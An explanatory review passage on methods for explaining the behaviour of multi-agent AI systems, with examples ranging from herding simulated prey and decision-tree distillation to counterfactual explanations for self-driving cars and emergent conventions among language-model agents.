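Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, search for all the smallest sets of corrections that would rescue a run. For the first letter, the answer is one set containing both corrections. For the second, it is two sets with one correction in each. A list of these sets keeps the distinction that Shapley values lose. The method works as follows:

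1. Draw a graph of which messages and events depended on which others.
2. Keep only the events that could have affected the failure.
3. Use the graph to choose single events and pairs of events to correct.
4. Rerun the task with each correction to see whether it succeeds.

In a pilot with four language-model agents and 24 failures, the method found exactly the right sets every time. It averaged 10 calls to a language model per case, compared with 21 without the shortcut. Correcting single events missed the failures that needed two corrections. The pilot is the most direct evidence so far about joint causes in teams, but 24 cases are very few, and the method looks only for sets up to a size fixed in advance.

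The number of reruns needed to find a set of steps grows quickly with the size of the set. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied had 66 steps on average. A run of that length has 66 single steps to correct, 2,145 pairs and 45,760 groups of three, and each needs several reruns because the agents' behaviour varies. A search therefore has to rely on the graph to rule most of them out, and if the graph omits one agent's influence on another, the search may never test the right combination.

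## Simulated prey that learn to herd

Shapley values can divide credit among the inputs to one agent's decision as well as among the members of a team. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, used them to study simulated prey that bunch together and move in the same direction, although nothing in their reward favours grouping. The researchers wanted to know which inputs influence a single prey's movement, and how these individual responses produce a herd.

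### Predators, prey and their rewards

The setting comes from Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*. Predators and prey are discs that move around a flat square. In the open version, an agent that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge, and in the confined version the square has walls. At every step, a prey's neural network receives:

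- its own position, velocity and heading;
- the relative positions and headings of up to six predators, nearest first;
- the relative positions and headings of up to six other prey, nearest first.

The network then sets how fast the prey turns and how hard it accelerates. All the prey use the same network. A predator gains 1 point when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. Both incur a small penalty for turning and accelerating, and the confined version also penalizes touching a wall. Prey stay in the simulation after a predator catches them, so a herd can't form simply because predators have removed the stragglers.

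Li and colleagues trained three predators and ten prey together for 2,000 episodes, then ran the trained network in 50 prey. They measured alignment by comparing each prey's heading with its nearest neighbour's. The score is 1 for identical headings and averages about 0.64 for random ones. Alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82 during training and reached about 0.96 in established flocks. When they trained prey without predators, neither alignment nor spacing changed, so the penalties for movement are not enough to produce a flock.

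Mi and colleagues describe three patterns. In the open square with predators, the prey align and move closer together, which is herding. If the researchers remove the predators after training, the prey stay aligned but don't move any closer together, which is flocking. When the square has walls, the prey swirl around it, with or without predators. Li and colleagues saw swirling only when touching a wall carried a penalty.

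### Scoring a prey's inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that calculates Shapley values for a network's inputs instead of for team members. SHAP starts from the network's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the output.

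A network can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill in the hidden ones, and the scores depend on how it does this. Suppose a prey turns right (+1) when the nearest predator is on its left and turns left (−1) when the predator is on its right. Each happens half the time. The prey ignores its neighbours, but they are fleeing the same predator, so the nearest neighbour always heads the same way as the prey. One method fills in a hidden input with values from randomly chosen moments. Another uses only moments that match the inputs already revealed. For a right turn, they give:

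| Inputs revealed | Average output, random moments | Average output, matching moments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Predator's side | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour's heading | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for predator's side** | 1 | ½ |
| **Score for neighbour's heading** | 0 | ½ |

With matching moments, the neighbour's heading gets half the credit even though the prey ignores it, because the heading reveals where the predator is. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for random moments because, in their view, hiding an input should count as an intervention on the network. But random moments can produce impossible combinations, such as a neighbour running straight at the predator, and the network's response to these may mean little. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using matching moments, but their practical shortcuts treat the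 inputs as independent, which amounts to using random moments.

Even the method that Janzing and colleagues prefer intervenes on the network's inputs, not on the world. Moving a real predator would make the neighbours move too, and the prey would respond to all of these movements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the causal meaning of such attribution scores as an open problem, because they have a causal interpretation only under restrictive conditions.

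Mi and colleagues calculated SHAP scores for 50 prey over 500 steps, using 100 random background samples. The nearest predator's position had the largest effect on turning. No input had much effect on acceleration, but acceleration could still matter, because every input would score zero for a prey that always accelerated as hard as it could. The researchers therefore fixed acceleration at its maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups. This is good evidence that prey don't need to vary their acceleration to herd.

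The predator's x and y coordinates received different scores, even though the open square is the same along both axes. Mi and colleagues suggest that the recorded movements favoured some directions, and that predators at the same distance require different turns depending on their bearing. The network may also treat the axes differently, since nothing in the training forces it to treat them alike. Rotating all the recorded scenes by 90 degrees and recalculating the scores would help to test this, because the x and y scores should swap if the network treats all directions alike. Neither coordinate means much to a prey by itself, so scores for the predator's distance and bearing would be easier to interpret.

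*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. In its example, a car turns right because a road sign points right. The left-hand route is just as long, so the sign explains the turn but has no effect on the length of the journey. The scores that Mi and colleagues calculated likewise explain only turning, and do not show which inputs keep a prey alive or make a herd form.

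### Training new prey without an input

Mi and colleagues retrained the prey with some inputs hidden to find out which ones herding requires. They tested the result with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The prey still aligned when trained without their neighbours' headings, but showed no coordination when trained without relative positions.

The first result shows that prey can learn to align without sensing which way the others face, as locusts and zebrafish may also do. It doesn't show that the original prey ignored this information, because retraining produces a different network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the difference can be. Blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in a set of photographs cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%. A new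 classifier trained on the altered photographs reached about 64%, because the remaining pixels still contained much of the information. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) explains that attribution reflects what a model has learned to use, while the results of retraining also depend on what information remains in the data. Beechey and colleagues add that an agent trained on fewer inputs is solving a different problem, so its policy may not resemble the original.

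A more direct test would scramble the neighbours' headings while the original prey are running. The weakness of this approach is that unfamiliar inputs can themselves disrupt behaviour. Some of the classifier's fall to 0.5% came from the unfamiliar look of the photographs and not from the lost information. But if the prey still herded with scrambled headings, that would be good evidence that they do not use their neighbours' headings.

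The second result is less surprising, because prey that can't tell where the predators are can hardly learn to avoid them. Mi and colleagues do not say what happens if they hide only the positions of other prey, which would test whether the prey need to respond to one another at all. They may not need to, because several prey fleeing the same predator will run the same way.

Li and colleagues answered this objection by removing the predators after training. The prey stayed aligned, so they could not have been fleeing in the same direction. But another common cause is possible. The program fills the empty predator slots with zeros, which are also the coordinates of a predator at the prey's own position. Every prey then receives the same information about predators, uses the same network and senses its own heading in the square, so they could all settle on one heading without responding to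 one another. Hiding the prey from one another would test this explanation too.

### Mapping where a prey would turn

SHAP scores don't show how one prey's turns add up to a herd. Mi and colleagues therefore devised the Agent Response Map:

1. Freeze the simulation at one moment.
2. Place a virtual prey at some point in the square. The real agents cannot sense it.
3. Work out what a prey would observe from that point.
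4. Feed this observation into the trained network and record the output, such as how fast the prey would turn.
5. Repeat for points all over the square, and colour each one according to the output.

This intervention changes one agent's position and holds everything else constant. A prey's inputs include its own heading and velocity, so the map may differ for a prey facing another way.

The maps of turning showed sharp lines that matched the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram. A Voronoi diagram divides a space into one region for each predator, containing all the points closer to that predator than to any other. On a boundary, the two nearest predators are equally far away. Prey that began scattered across the square converged on these boundaries and moved along them. The predators were held still for 100 steps, hunted for 50 and were then held still again. As the predators' movement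 shifted the boundaries, the prey followed them.

Mi and colleagues checked the finding in two ways. They first calculated how steeply the turning rate changed across the map, and found a gradient of about 40 at the boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. They then measured the prey's average distance from the nearest boundary, which settled at about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for three rule-based models (Reynolds's boids, the Vicsek model and a model by Couzin and colleagues). After a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of a boundary and soon returned, while the three rule-based groups strayed farther.

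The steep gradient is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network's inputs are sorted by distance to each predator, so they also jump at a Voronoi boundary. Suppose two predators stand at 0 and 1 on a line. For a prey at 0.49, the nearest predator is 0.49 to the left. If the prey moves to 0.51, the other predator becomes the nearest, 0.49 to the right. The prey has moved by 0.02, but the first position on the list of inputs has changed by 0.98. Even an untrained network's output would probably change suddenly there. Drawing the map for an untrained network would show how much of the gradient comes from the sorting.

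The prey's movements are better evidence, since they go to the boundaries and return when pushed away. Mi and colleagues conclude that the prey have implicitly learned the geometry of their surroundings, but a much simpler rule would have a similar effect. If each prey flees the nearest predator, one at 0.3 on the line runs right and one at 0.6 runs left, so both end up near the boundary at 0.5 without needing to represent a Voronoi diagram. The three rule-based models are poor tests of this idea because, in their standard forms, they describe how animals respond to their own kind and not to predators. The rule "turn away from the nearest predator" would have been a fairer comparison.

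Under either account, prey that head for the same few boundary lines will end up close together, which explains much of the herding. It can't explain the flocking, which occurs without predators and therefore without boundaries.

The researchers also applied the map to the critic, which predicts future reward. For the prey inside walls, they fixed the nearest predator's apparent position so that it gave no information about direction. The prey still swirled, and the predicted reward was lower nearer the walls. This helps explain why prey keep away from the walls, but not why they all circle together.

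In a separate task, robots had to spread out and fill a star or a letter B. The predicted reward was highest in the empty middle of the shape at first, then nearer the edge as the middle filled up. This is less surprising than the herding, because robots could earn a reward only inside the shape. The critic also doesn't choose the robots' actions, so its map of predicted reward may not show where a robot will go.

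The main limitation of the Agent Response Map is that it holds every other agent still. If two prey approach the same gap, each one's map treats the other as stationary, although each will react as the other moves. A series of maps would record how the situation changed, but not which prey's reaction caused the other's. The map shows which positions attract a single agent, but getting from that to the herd's behaviour still requires running the simulation.

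Mi and colleagues did not compare the map with other explanation methods, saying that no existing tool does the same job. They also did not test whether seeing a map helps people predict the prey's movements. Other researchers have tried different ways of making the behaviour of trained groups easier to understand, and some could be useful here.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

Researchers can train a decision tree, which decides by a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a neural network. This is a form of policy distillation:

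1. Run the trained network and record what it does in each situation.
2. Train a tree to make the same choices.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and record what the network would have done in the situations that arise.
4. Add these records to the training data and repeat from step 2.

The third step matters because a tree's mistakes take the agent into situations that the network would have avoided. In a group, they also change the situations that the other agents face. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, therefore gave more weight to moments when a poor joint action would cost the whole team most. Their trees were at most four tests deep, so a reader could follow any decision in four steps. The table compares them with the networks they imitated, and lower numbers are better:

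| Task | Measure | Networks | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights at three junctions in Cologne | Queue length | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Traffic lights at seven junctions in Ingolstadt | Queue length | 23.0 | 19.8 |
| Three agents covering three targets | Total penalty | 122.7 | 144.5 |

In Cologne, the difference between the trees and the networks is within the margin of error, but in Ingolstadt the trees were clearly better. This makes the trees attractive as replacements, but it also means that they don't explain the networks accurately, since they must have done something different to get a better result. Chen and colleagues tested the trees' performance and training time, but not whether people could understand them.

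A tree that copies a network closely may be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studied simulated drones that message one another while searching for targets. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, but each tree had about 1,800 tests. The trees also needed 50 specially designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time.

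If each decision had an independent 97.9% chance of matching, a drone and its tree would agree throughout a 200-step run only about 1.4% of the time. Most of the disagreements (68%) occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. The trees were therefore least reliable where the drones had the most opportunity to influence one another, which is where accuracy matters most for studying collective behaviour.

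Farooq and Iqbal built their trees mainly for a computer to check. Using the trees, they estimated a 0.3% chance of a collision, close to the 0.2% they found by simulating the networks. The estimates for teamwork were less accurate. The trees gave a 43.8% chance of capturing every target, compared with 48.2% for the networks. For human readers, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 tests that matter most for safety.

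Distilling the prey's network into a decision tree would be a good way to follow up the work on herding. If prey controlled by a tree with only a few tests of the nearest predator's position still formed a herd, that would support the simple fleeing rule.

### Building concepts into the network

Another approach is to make part of the network readable from the start. A concept bottleneck model first calculates a small set of intermediate quantities, called concepts, such as "an ally needs help", and bases its output on them. In the original design, people choose the concepts and label examples of them. A user can then intervene inside the model by correcting a concept and see how the output changes.

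Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with 16 concepts on foraging tasks and battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. They report better results than several standard methods. If the network gives a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept applies, the expert can set the probability to 1. However, the concepts are in the part of the program that combines the agents' separate estimates into one for the team, and each agent still chooses its actions using an ordinary network. Training also rewards only accurate predictions of the team's future reward, which does not ensure that a concept matches an idea a person would recognise.

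Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, moved the concepts into the agents, so that each agent's estimate of an action's value depends on them. The teams performed competitively on similar games. One part of the training favours concepts that retain enough information to reconstruct what the agent observed. The program discovers the concepts itself, so people don't have to label examples, but they then have to work out what each concept means. A related problem in concept models is leakage, in which extra information gets past the bottleneck. A concept that seems to mean "an enemy is near" might also carry information about the agent's health, so a person who changed it would change both.

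### Summarising what the group does

Most people who supervise a team need to know what it will do, and may not care how its networks work. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes summaries of a team's behaviour and explanations that answer users' questions about it. It is also unusual in this field for testing both on people. In one study, each of 20 participants used both the new summaries and a baseline that showed the agents' likely sequences of tasks side by side. Another 21 people tested the explanations. Participants earned bonuses for answering questions correctly, and scoring their answers measures understanding better than asking whether they liked what they saw.

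The groups were small, with average ages of about 23 and 24, so the findings may not apply to experienced operators. Participants also answered questions about summaries and explanations they had in front of them, so correct answers don't show that they could predict what the team would do in an unfamiliar situation.

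## Self-driving cars at a junction and explanations by simulated alternatives

A summary can help someone who supervises a team, but a passenger whose self-driving car suddenly changes lanes wants to know why. CEMA and AXIS, two systems from a group at the University of Edinburgh, answer such questions by rerunning the traffic in a simulator under different conditions and recording what the car does.

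### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews, for AI researchers, what philosophers and psychologists have found about everyday explanations. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another they expected, which Miller calls the foil. "Why did you change lanes?" may mean "Why didn't you stay in your lane?" or "Why didn't you move to the right instead?" "The car in front was slowing down" answers the first question but not the second. A contrastive question like these is often easier to answer than a plain "why" question, because the answer only has to cover what differs between the two cases.

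People also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and a statistic rarely satisfies them without a cause. When they explain an action, they tend to mention what the agent wanted or believed. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched a film of moving triangles and a circle described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Goals are useful in explanations because someone with a goal will look for another route if something blocks the usual one.

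In one study, participants tended to explain why some friends went to a department store by mentioning a shared desire, such as spending the day together. They more often mentioned background circumstances, such as a sale, when explaining why unconnected shoppers went to the same store. Miller also describes a rising crime rate, which results from many intentional acts although no criminal intends to raise it.

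### Ranking causes with CEMA

CEMA, first published in 2023, looks for both purposes and causes. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied it to a car whose planning program predicts where nearby cars are going and then searches for a good route:

1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many continuations, drawing the other cars' destinations and paths at random from the planner's predictions.
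3. For each run, record whether the self-driving car took the action, what the other cars did, and results such as travel time and collisions.
4. To find the purpose, compare the average results of runs with and without the action.
5. To find the causes, fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts from the other cars' behaviour whether the action occurs. Rank each feature of their behaviour by its weight in the model.

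The ranking follows a psychological theory of how people select causes. Gyevnar (2024) writes in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* that a feature gets a large causal effect when the outcome occurs if and only if the feature is present.

In one test, a self-driving car is approaching a junction and intends to go straight on. Another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car moves into the left lane. CEMA simulated 100 continuations. Suppose they came out like this (the numbers are made up):

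| Other car | Self-driving car | Runs | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to turn right | Changes lanes | 54 | 21 seconds |
| Slows to turn right | Stays in lane | 6 | 26 seconds |
| Goes straight on | Changes lanes | 4 | 20 seconds |
| Goes straight on | Stays in lane | 36 | 20 seconds |

The self-driving car changes lanes in 90% of the runs where the other car slows down and in 10% of the rest, so slowing down ranks high. A feature that is the same in every run, such as the number of lanes, gets no weight, even though the car could not have changed lanes on a single-lane road. This suits a passenger, who already knows how many lanes there are.

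The purpose of the lane change is harder to find. In this example, changing lanes saves five seconds whenever the other car slows down, yet the average travel time is 20.9 seconds both with and without a lane change. The averages match because most runs without a lane change are runs where the road ahead was clear. Gyevnar and colleagues compare their calculation to a randomised trial, but a trial assigns treatment by chance, whereas the planner changes lanes in response to the traffic. When CEMA looks for a purpose, it reduces this problem by rewinding only to just before the lane change. The other car is already braking by then, so the runs differ less.

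To find the causes, CEMA rewinds further, so that the other car's earlier behaviour can vary too. It also splits each run at the start of the lane change and analyses the two parts separately. In the real test, it found that the other car's cutting in mattered before the lane change and its slowing down mattered afterwards.

CEMA then turned the results into short answers to a passenger's questions. According to these answers, the lane change would shorten the journey because the other car would be slower, and the other car would be slower because it was going to brake and turn right. If the other car had not cut in, the self-driving car would have gone straight on. The answers are contrastive and mention one or two causes at a time, as Miller recommends. However, braking, being slower and turning right usually occur together, so the regression cannot reliably show which of them the planner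 responds to.

### A simulator in place of a causal graph

A structural causal model of the junction would need an equation for everything that might influence the car. Gyevnar and colleagues advise against this because it is hard to include every factor and keep the model readable, and because the model may become too large to use and may need frequent revision as traffic changes. CEMA needs only a program that can continue the scene from any moment.

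That program still contains causal assumptions, since it determines how a car behaves when another one brakes. CEMA has an advantage because it can run the same planner that drives the car. Someone who wanted to explain the behaviour of a human driver, or of another company's car, would first have to build a model of that driver or car.

The simulator must also produce the relevant alternatives. The planner sometimes gives a possible path almost no chance, so CEMA adds 0.1 to the probability of each path and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 for three paths become 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08. When Gyevnar and colleagues increased the added amount until all the paths were almost equally likely, the weights in the ranking hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on exact probabilities, but it doesn't show what happens if the planner fails to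 predict a path at all.

CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in all four test scenarios. The experts had developed the planner, and some of them also worked on CEMA, so they knew how the car made decisions but were not independent. In another test with 20 vehicles on a wider version of the road, which gave 180 features, CEMA still found the same main causes.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

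CEMA's users cannot simply type a question, because the researchers coded each one by hand. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gave this work to a language model in a system called AXIS:

1. A program describes the scene in text and gives it to the model with the user's question.
2. The model chooses a query. It can look up what a car was doing, remove a car, add one, or make a car do something else from a given time.
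3. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the result as text.
4. The model writes a draft explanation.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until it decides it has enough information or has used ten rounds, then writes its final answer.

In the lane-change example, the model can remove the car that cut in, and the self-driving car then stays in its lane. The model can also force the self-driving car to stay in its lane behind the other car, which makes the journey slower and less safe. These queries are interventions in Pearl's sense, so, at least inside the simulator, their results are better evidence of a cause than CEMA's correlations.

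The quality of the evidence depends on which queries the model chooses. In the paper's illustration, the model looks up what a third car was doing, finds that it was giving way, and concludes that it had no influence. The lookup does not test that conclusion, which the model could have tested by removing the third car from the simulation.

### Ten scenarios and five models

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with 22 questions across ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. All the drivers behaved sensibly in five scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally in two, and a vehicle was hidden from view in three.

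They compared AXIS with the same language models working from the scene description alone. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind current ones. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5, which gave each explanation three kinds of score:

- **Correctness:** how well it agreed with the researchers' own account of the scenario, from 1 to 5.
- **Preference:** whether it seemed satisfying, complete, detailed enough and helpful for deciding when to trust the car, also from 1 to 5.
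- **Prediction:** whether the judge, after reading it, could pick the car's destination and next manoeuvre from four options each.

The published scores for AXIS come from the "best round", which the researchers selected using the judge's scores for correctness and preference. A passenger would have no such judge to choose between drafts. The earlier version of the paper, by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), also gives average scores for all the drafts in each scenario. The table includes an overall average calculated from these, with each scenario weighted by its number of questions:

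| Model | Correctness without simulator | AXIS, best round | AXIS, all drafts | Destination: without, with AXIS | Manoeuvre: without, with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
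| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

In the best round, AXIS made every model's explanations more correct, by 0.43 points on average. Over all drafts, the average gain was about half as large, with Llama gaining almost nothing and DeepSeek-R1 getting slightly worse. The best round probably overstates what AXIS can do, while the average over all drafts probably understates it because it includes early drafts, written before the model had made many queries.

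DeepSeek-V3's preference score rose from 2.69 to 3.49, while GPT-4.1's and Llama's fell by about 0.4 and the other two models' scores hardly changed. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which was unfair because the models had been instructed not to include raw data.

AXIS did worst when the cause was unusual or out of sight. The models mostly ignored irrational driving and never tried making another car behave irrationally. In the scenarios with a hidden vehicle, the models were told there might be one, but they either missed its influence or assumed that every other car was hidden. Llama also sometimes queried an irrelevant car late in the process and based its next explanation entirely on the result.

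### Correct explanations and plausible ones

A language model can judge many explanations cheaply, but its correctness scores depend on the reference answers, at least one of which contains a mistake. In the first scenario of the earlier version, the car moves right to prepare for a right turn, but in the reference answer it moves left. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that language models are biased judges and recommend comparing them with human judges.

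Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain videos of the scenarios, then had another 200 rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. The two kinds scored about the same overall, but CEMA's scored significantly higher when they were not marked as the car's own.

Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading explanations, and half answered afterwards. Those who had read explanations rated their trust about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale. This is an improvement only if the extra trust is warranted. Miller notes that someone who wants to win trust may prefer a persuasive explanation to the true one, and choosing the persuasive one would produce higher trust scores.

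*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of which kinds of explanation people like. In it, 382 people rated explanations that others had written for 14 driving scenarios. The writers had answered three kinds of question about a car: why it chose its actions to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would make it act differently. Answers about changes got lower ratings than answers about goals. The best predictor of a high rating was how strongly an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions.

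Part of this difference may come from the questions. The raters judged explanations of why the car acted as it did, but the people who described changes to the scene had not been asked to explain that. The writers knew only what the video showed and where the car was going, and neither they nor the raters could inspect its planner. The ratings therefore measure how good the explanations seemed, and an explanation that gave a plausible purpose could score well even if the planner had not used it.

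The AXIS study also tested whether explanations helped the judge predict the destination and the next manoeuvre. With no explanation, the judge got the destination right 56% of the time and the manoeuvre 53% of the time. With explanations written without the simulator, these figures averaged 52% and 53% over the five models, and with explanations from AXIS they averaged 65% and 57%. AXIS therefore seems to have helped with the destination but made little difference to the manoeuvre. There were only 22 questions for each model, so a single answer changes a model's score by 4.5 percentage points.

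Even the improvement for destinations may not reflect understanding. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the judge did better with short explanations because it could extract the answer from them more easily. An explanation that mentions that the car is heading straight on reveals its destination. Asking what the car would do in a new situation, for instance if the car in front sped up again, would be more informative.

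None of these studies asked people to predict what the cars would do, although participants in the CEMA study agreed more strongly that self-driving cars are predictable after reading explanations (an average of 3.3, compared with 3.1). People may also prefer explanations that aren't the most helpful. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of very simple programs, such as one that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit.

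### Asking why there is a traffic jam

CEMA and AXIS explain one car's action, though the explanation may mention several others. Gyevnár and colleagues' definition allows questions about several agents at once, but they tested only questions about one. They also don't know how well AXIS would work with many more vehicles. CEMA's test with 20 vehicles showed that it could filter out irrelevant cars, but in a traffic jam almost every car contributes.

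Rule 184, a cellular automaton used to model traffic, shows why removing one car at a time would not be enough. Suppose a circular road has ten spaces, and a car moves forward one space whenever the space ahead is empty. Six cars leave only four empty spaces, so at least two cars have to wait at every step. Removing any one car lets the remaining five soon spread out, and they never have to wait again. With seven cars, removing any one still leaves six, so the queue remains.

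Every car in the six-car ring therefore counts as a cause of the jam under the removal test, but no car in the seven-car ring does. People face the same difficulty when they try to divide credit or blame among a team of AI agents. The useful explanation of the jam is a fact about the group, that cars fill more than half of the spaces.

CEMA's approach could find this answer with some changes. A researcher could simulate many rings with different numbers of cars in different starting positions, and record whether cars still had to wait after a long time. The number of cars would predict this perfectly, while any one car's starting position would predict almost nothing. But the researcher would have to add the number of cars as a feature, because CEMA's current features describe individual vehicles. AXIS would need queries that change many cars at once, such as removing one in ten or making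 every driver leave a longer gap.

Explaining a jam on a real road would also require a more realistic simulator. CEMA's planner predicts the other cars' paths before each simulated run and then samples from them. This may be enough for a few seconds at a junction, but a jam grows as each driver brakes in response to the one in front. The simulator would have to reproduce those reactions and their delays, and the researcher would have to check it against real traffic.

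The question would need a precise outcome and a foil, meaning an alternative to compare it with. A jam might be defined as ten or more cars moving at walking pace for at least a minute. The answer to why there is a jam today but not yesterday might be the number of cars, while the answer to why it is on this road and not a parallel one might be a hill or a narrow bridge.

High ratings would be weak evidence that the explanation was good. People like explanations that mention a purpose, but a jam has no purpose, and the drivers' own purpose is to get somewhere quickly. The students who expected an accident or a police radar trap to cause every jam might well prefer an explanation that named one. As with the frisbee-pushing robots, it would be better to ask people to predict, for example, whether a jam would still form if drivers left longer gaps.

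## Populations of language-model agents

A simulated driver brakes according to a formula, so we can calculate what it will do next. An agent built on a language model reads a description of its situation and writes a reply, which can depend on anything in the text, including what other agents have done. The model's weights stay the same while the agents interact, but the history in each agent's prompt keeps changing, partly because of what the other agents do. The agent's local rule is therefore the model's response to that history.

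### A naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group of such agents settles on a shared convention. They used the naming game, which researchers had already tried with simple programs and with people:

1. Pick two of the group's 24 agents at random.
2. Show each agent the same ten letters in a random order, along with a record of its last five rounds.
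3. Ask each agent to choose a letter.
4. Give both agents 100 points if the letters match, and take 50 points from both if they don't.
5. Repeat with another random pair.

The prompt described a game between two players. It did not mention a group, and nobody earned points for wider agreement.

The researchers ran the game with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. With each model, the whole group settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds, except with Llama 2, which was slower. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

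Groups settled on different letters in different runs, but chose some much more often than others. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the group settled on A because most agents chose it first. But with a list of ten letters that left out A, Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, and their groups still favoured particular letters.

### How a fair first choice leads to a biased group

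To find the source of this bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models significantly preferred either letter in the first round, yet the groups tended to settle on M.

Llama 3.1's early choices help to explain this. Its agents chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round. In the second, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched (99.4%) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%), which favours neither letter. By the third round, the chance of choosing M had risen to 56.3%. The table compares each two-round history with its mirror image, in which Q and M change places. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns:

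| First two rounds | Chance of choosing M next | Mirror image: chance of choosing Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Chose M, then Q, with no match either time | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Chose Q without a match, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then chose Q without a match | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Almost four-fifths of the bias toward M comes from the top row, where the agent has failed twice.

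A small bias can decide the outcome because the agents' main habits, switching after a mismatch and keeping their letter after a match, do not change how many agents use each letter. When an agent using Q meets one using M and both switch, they only exchange letters. If every agent always followed these habits, a divided group would stay divided. Agreement therefore depends on the exceptions, which in Llama 3.1 favour M. As M spreads, agents that choose it also match their partners more often.

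Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true in practice, because it is hard to know which histories to test. The asymmetry in the table belongs to a single model, and a researcher could find it by giving one agent invented histories. But with five remembered rounds, there are 1,024 possible sequences of choices for two letters and ten billion for ten letters, and which of them an agent encounters depends on the group.

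### Overturning a convention

The researchers next started with groups in complete agreement and added agents that always used the other letter. Because this is an intervention, any change that follows is good evidence of the added agents' influence.

The share of committed agents needed to convert a group varied widely. One was enough in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents (2%), while one Llama 2 group needed 67%. Overturning agreement on M took more committed agents than overturning agreement on Q, and Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but language-model agents have no single threshold. For most of the models, the figure also depends on a time limit, because the researchers counted only conversions within 30 rounds.

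### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They showed a description of the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the move as the best response to a match, although fewer predicted that everyone would end up agreeing. The agents might therefore be reproducing published findings, and their agreement would look the same if it had emerged from their interactions. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code restricts an agent's options to the matched word after a match, which makes later matches trivial.

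Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this narrowing is a standard part of the naming game. It can even delay wider agreement, because different pairs become attached to different words. They also asked the models whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. Models that stuck to their first successful word, as the textbook advice recommends, would leave the group split.

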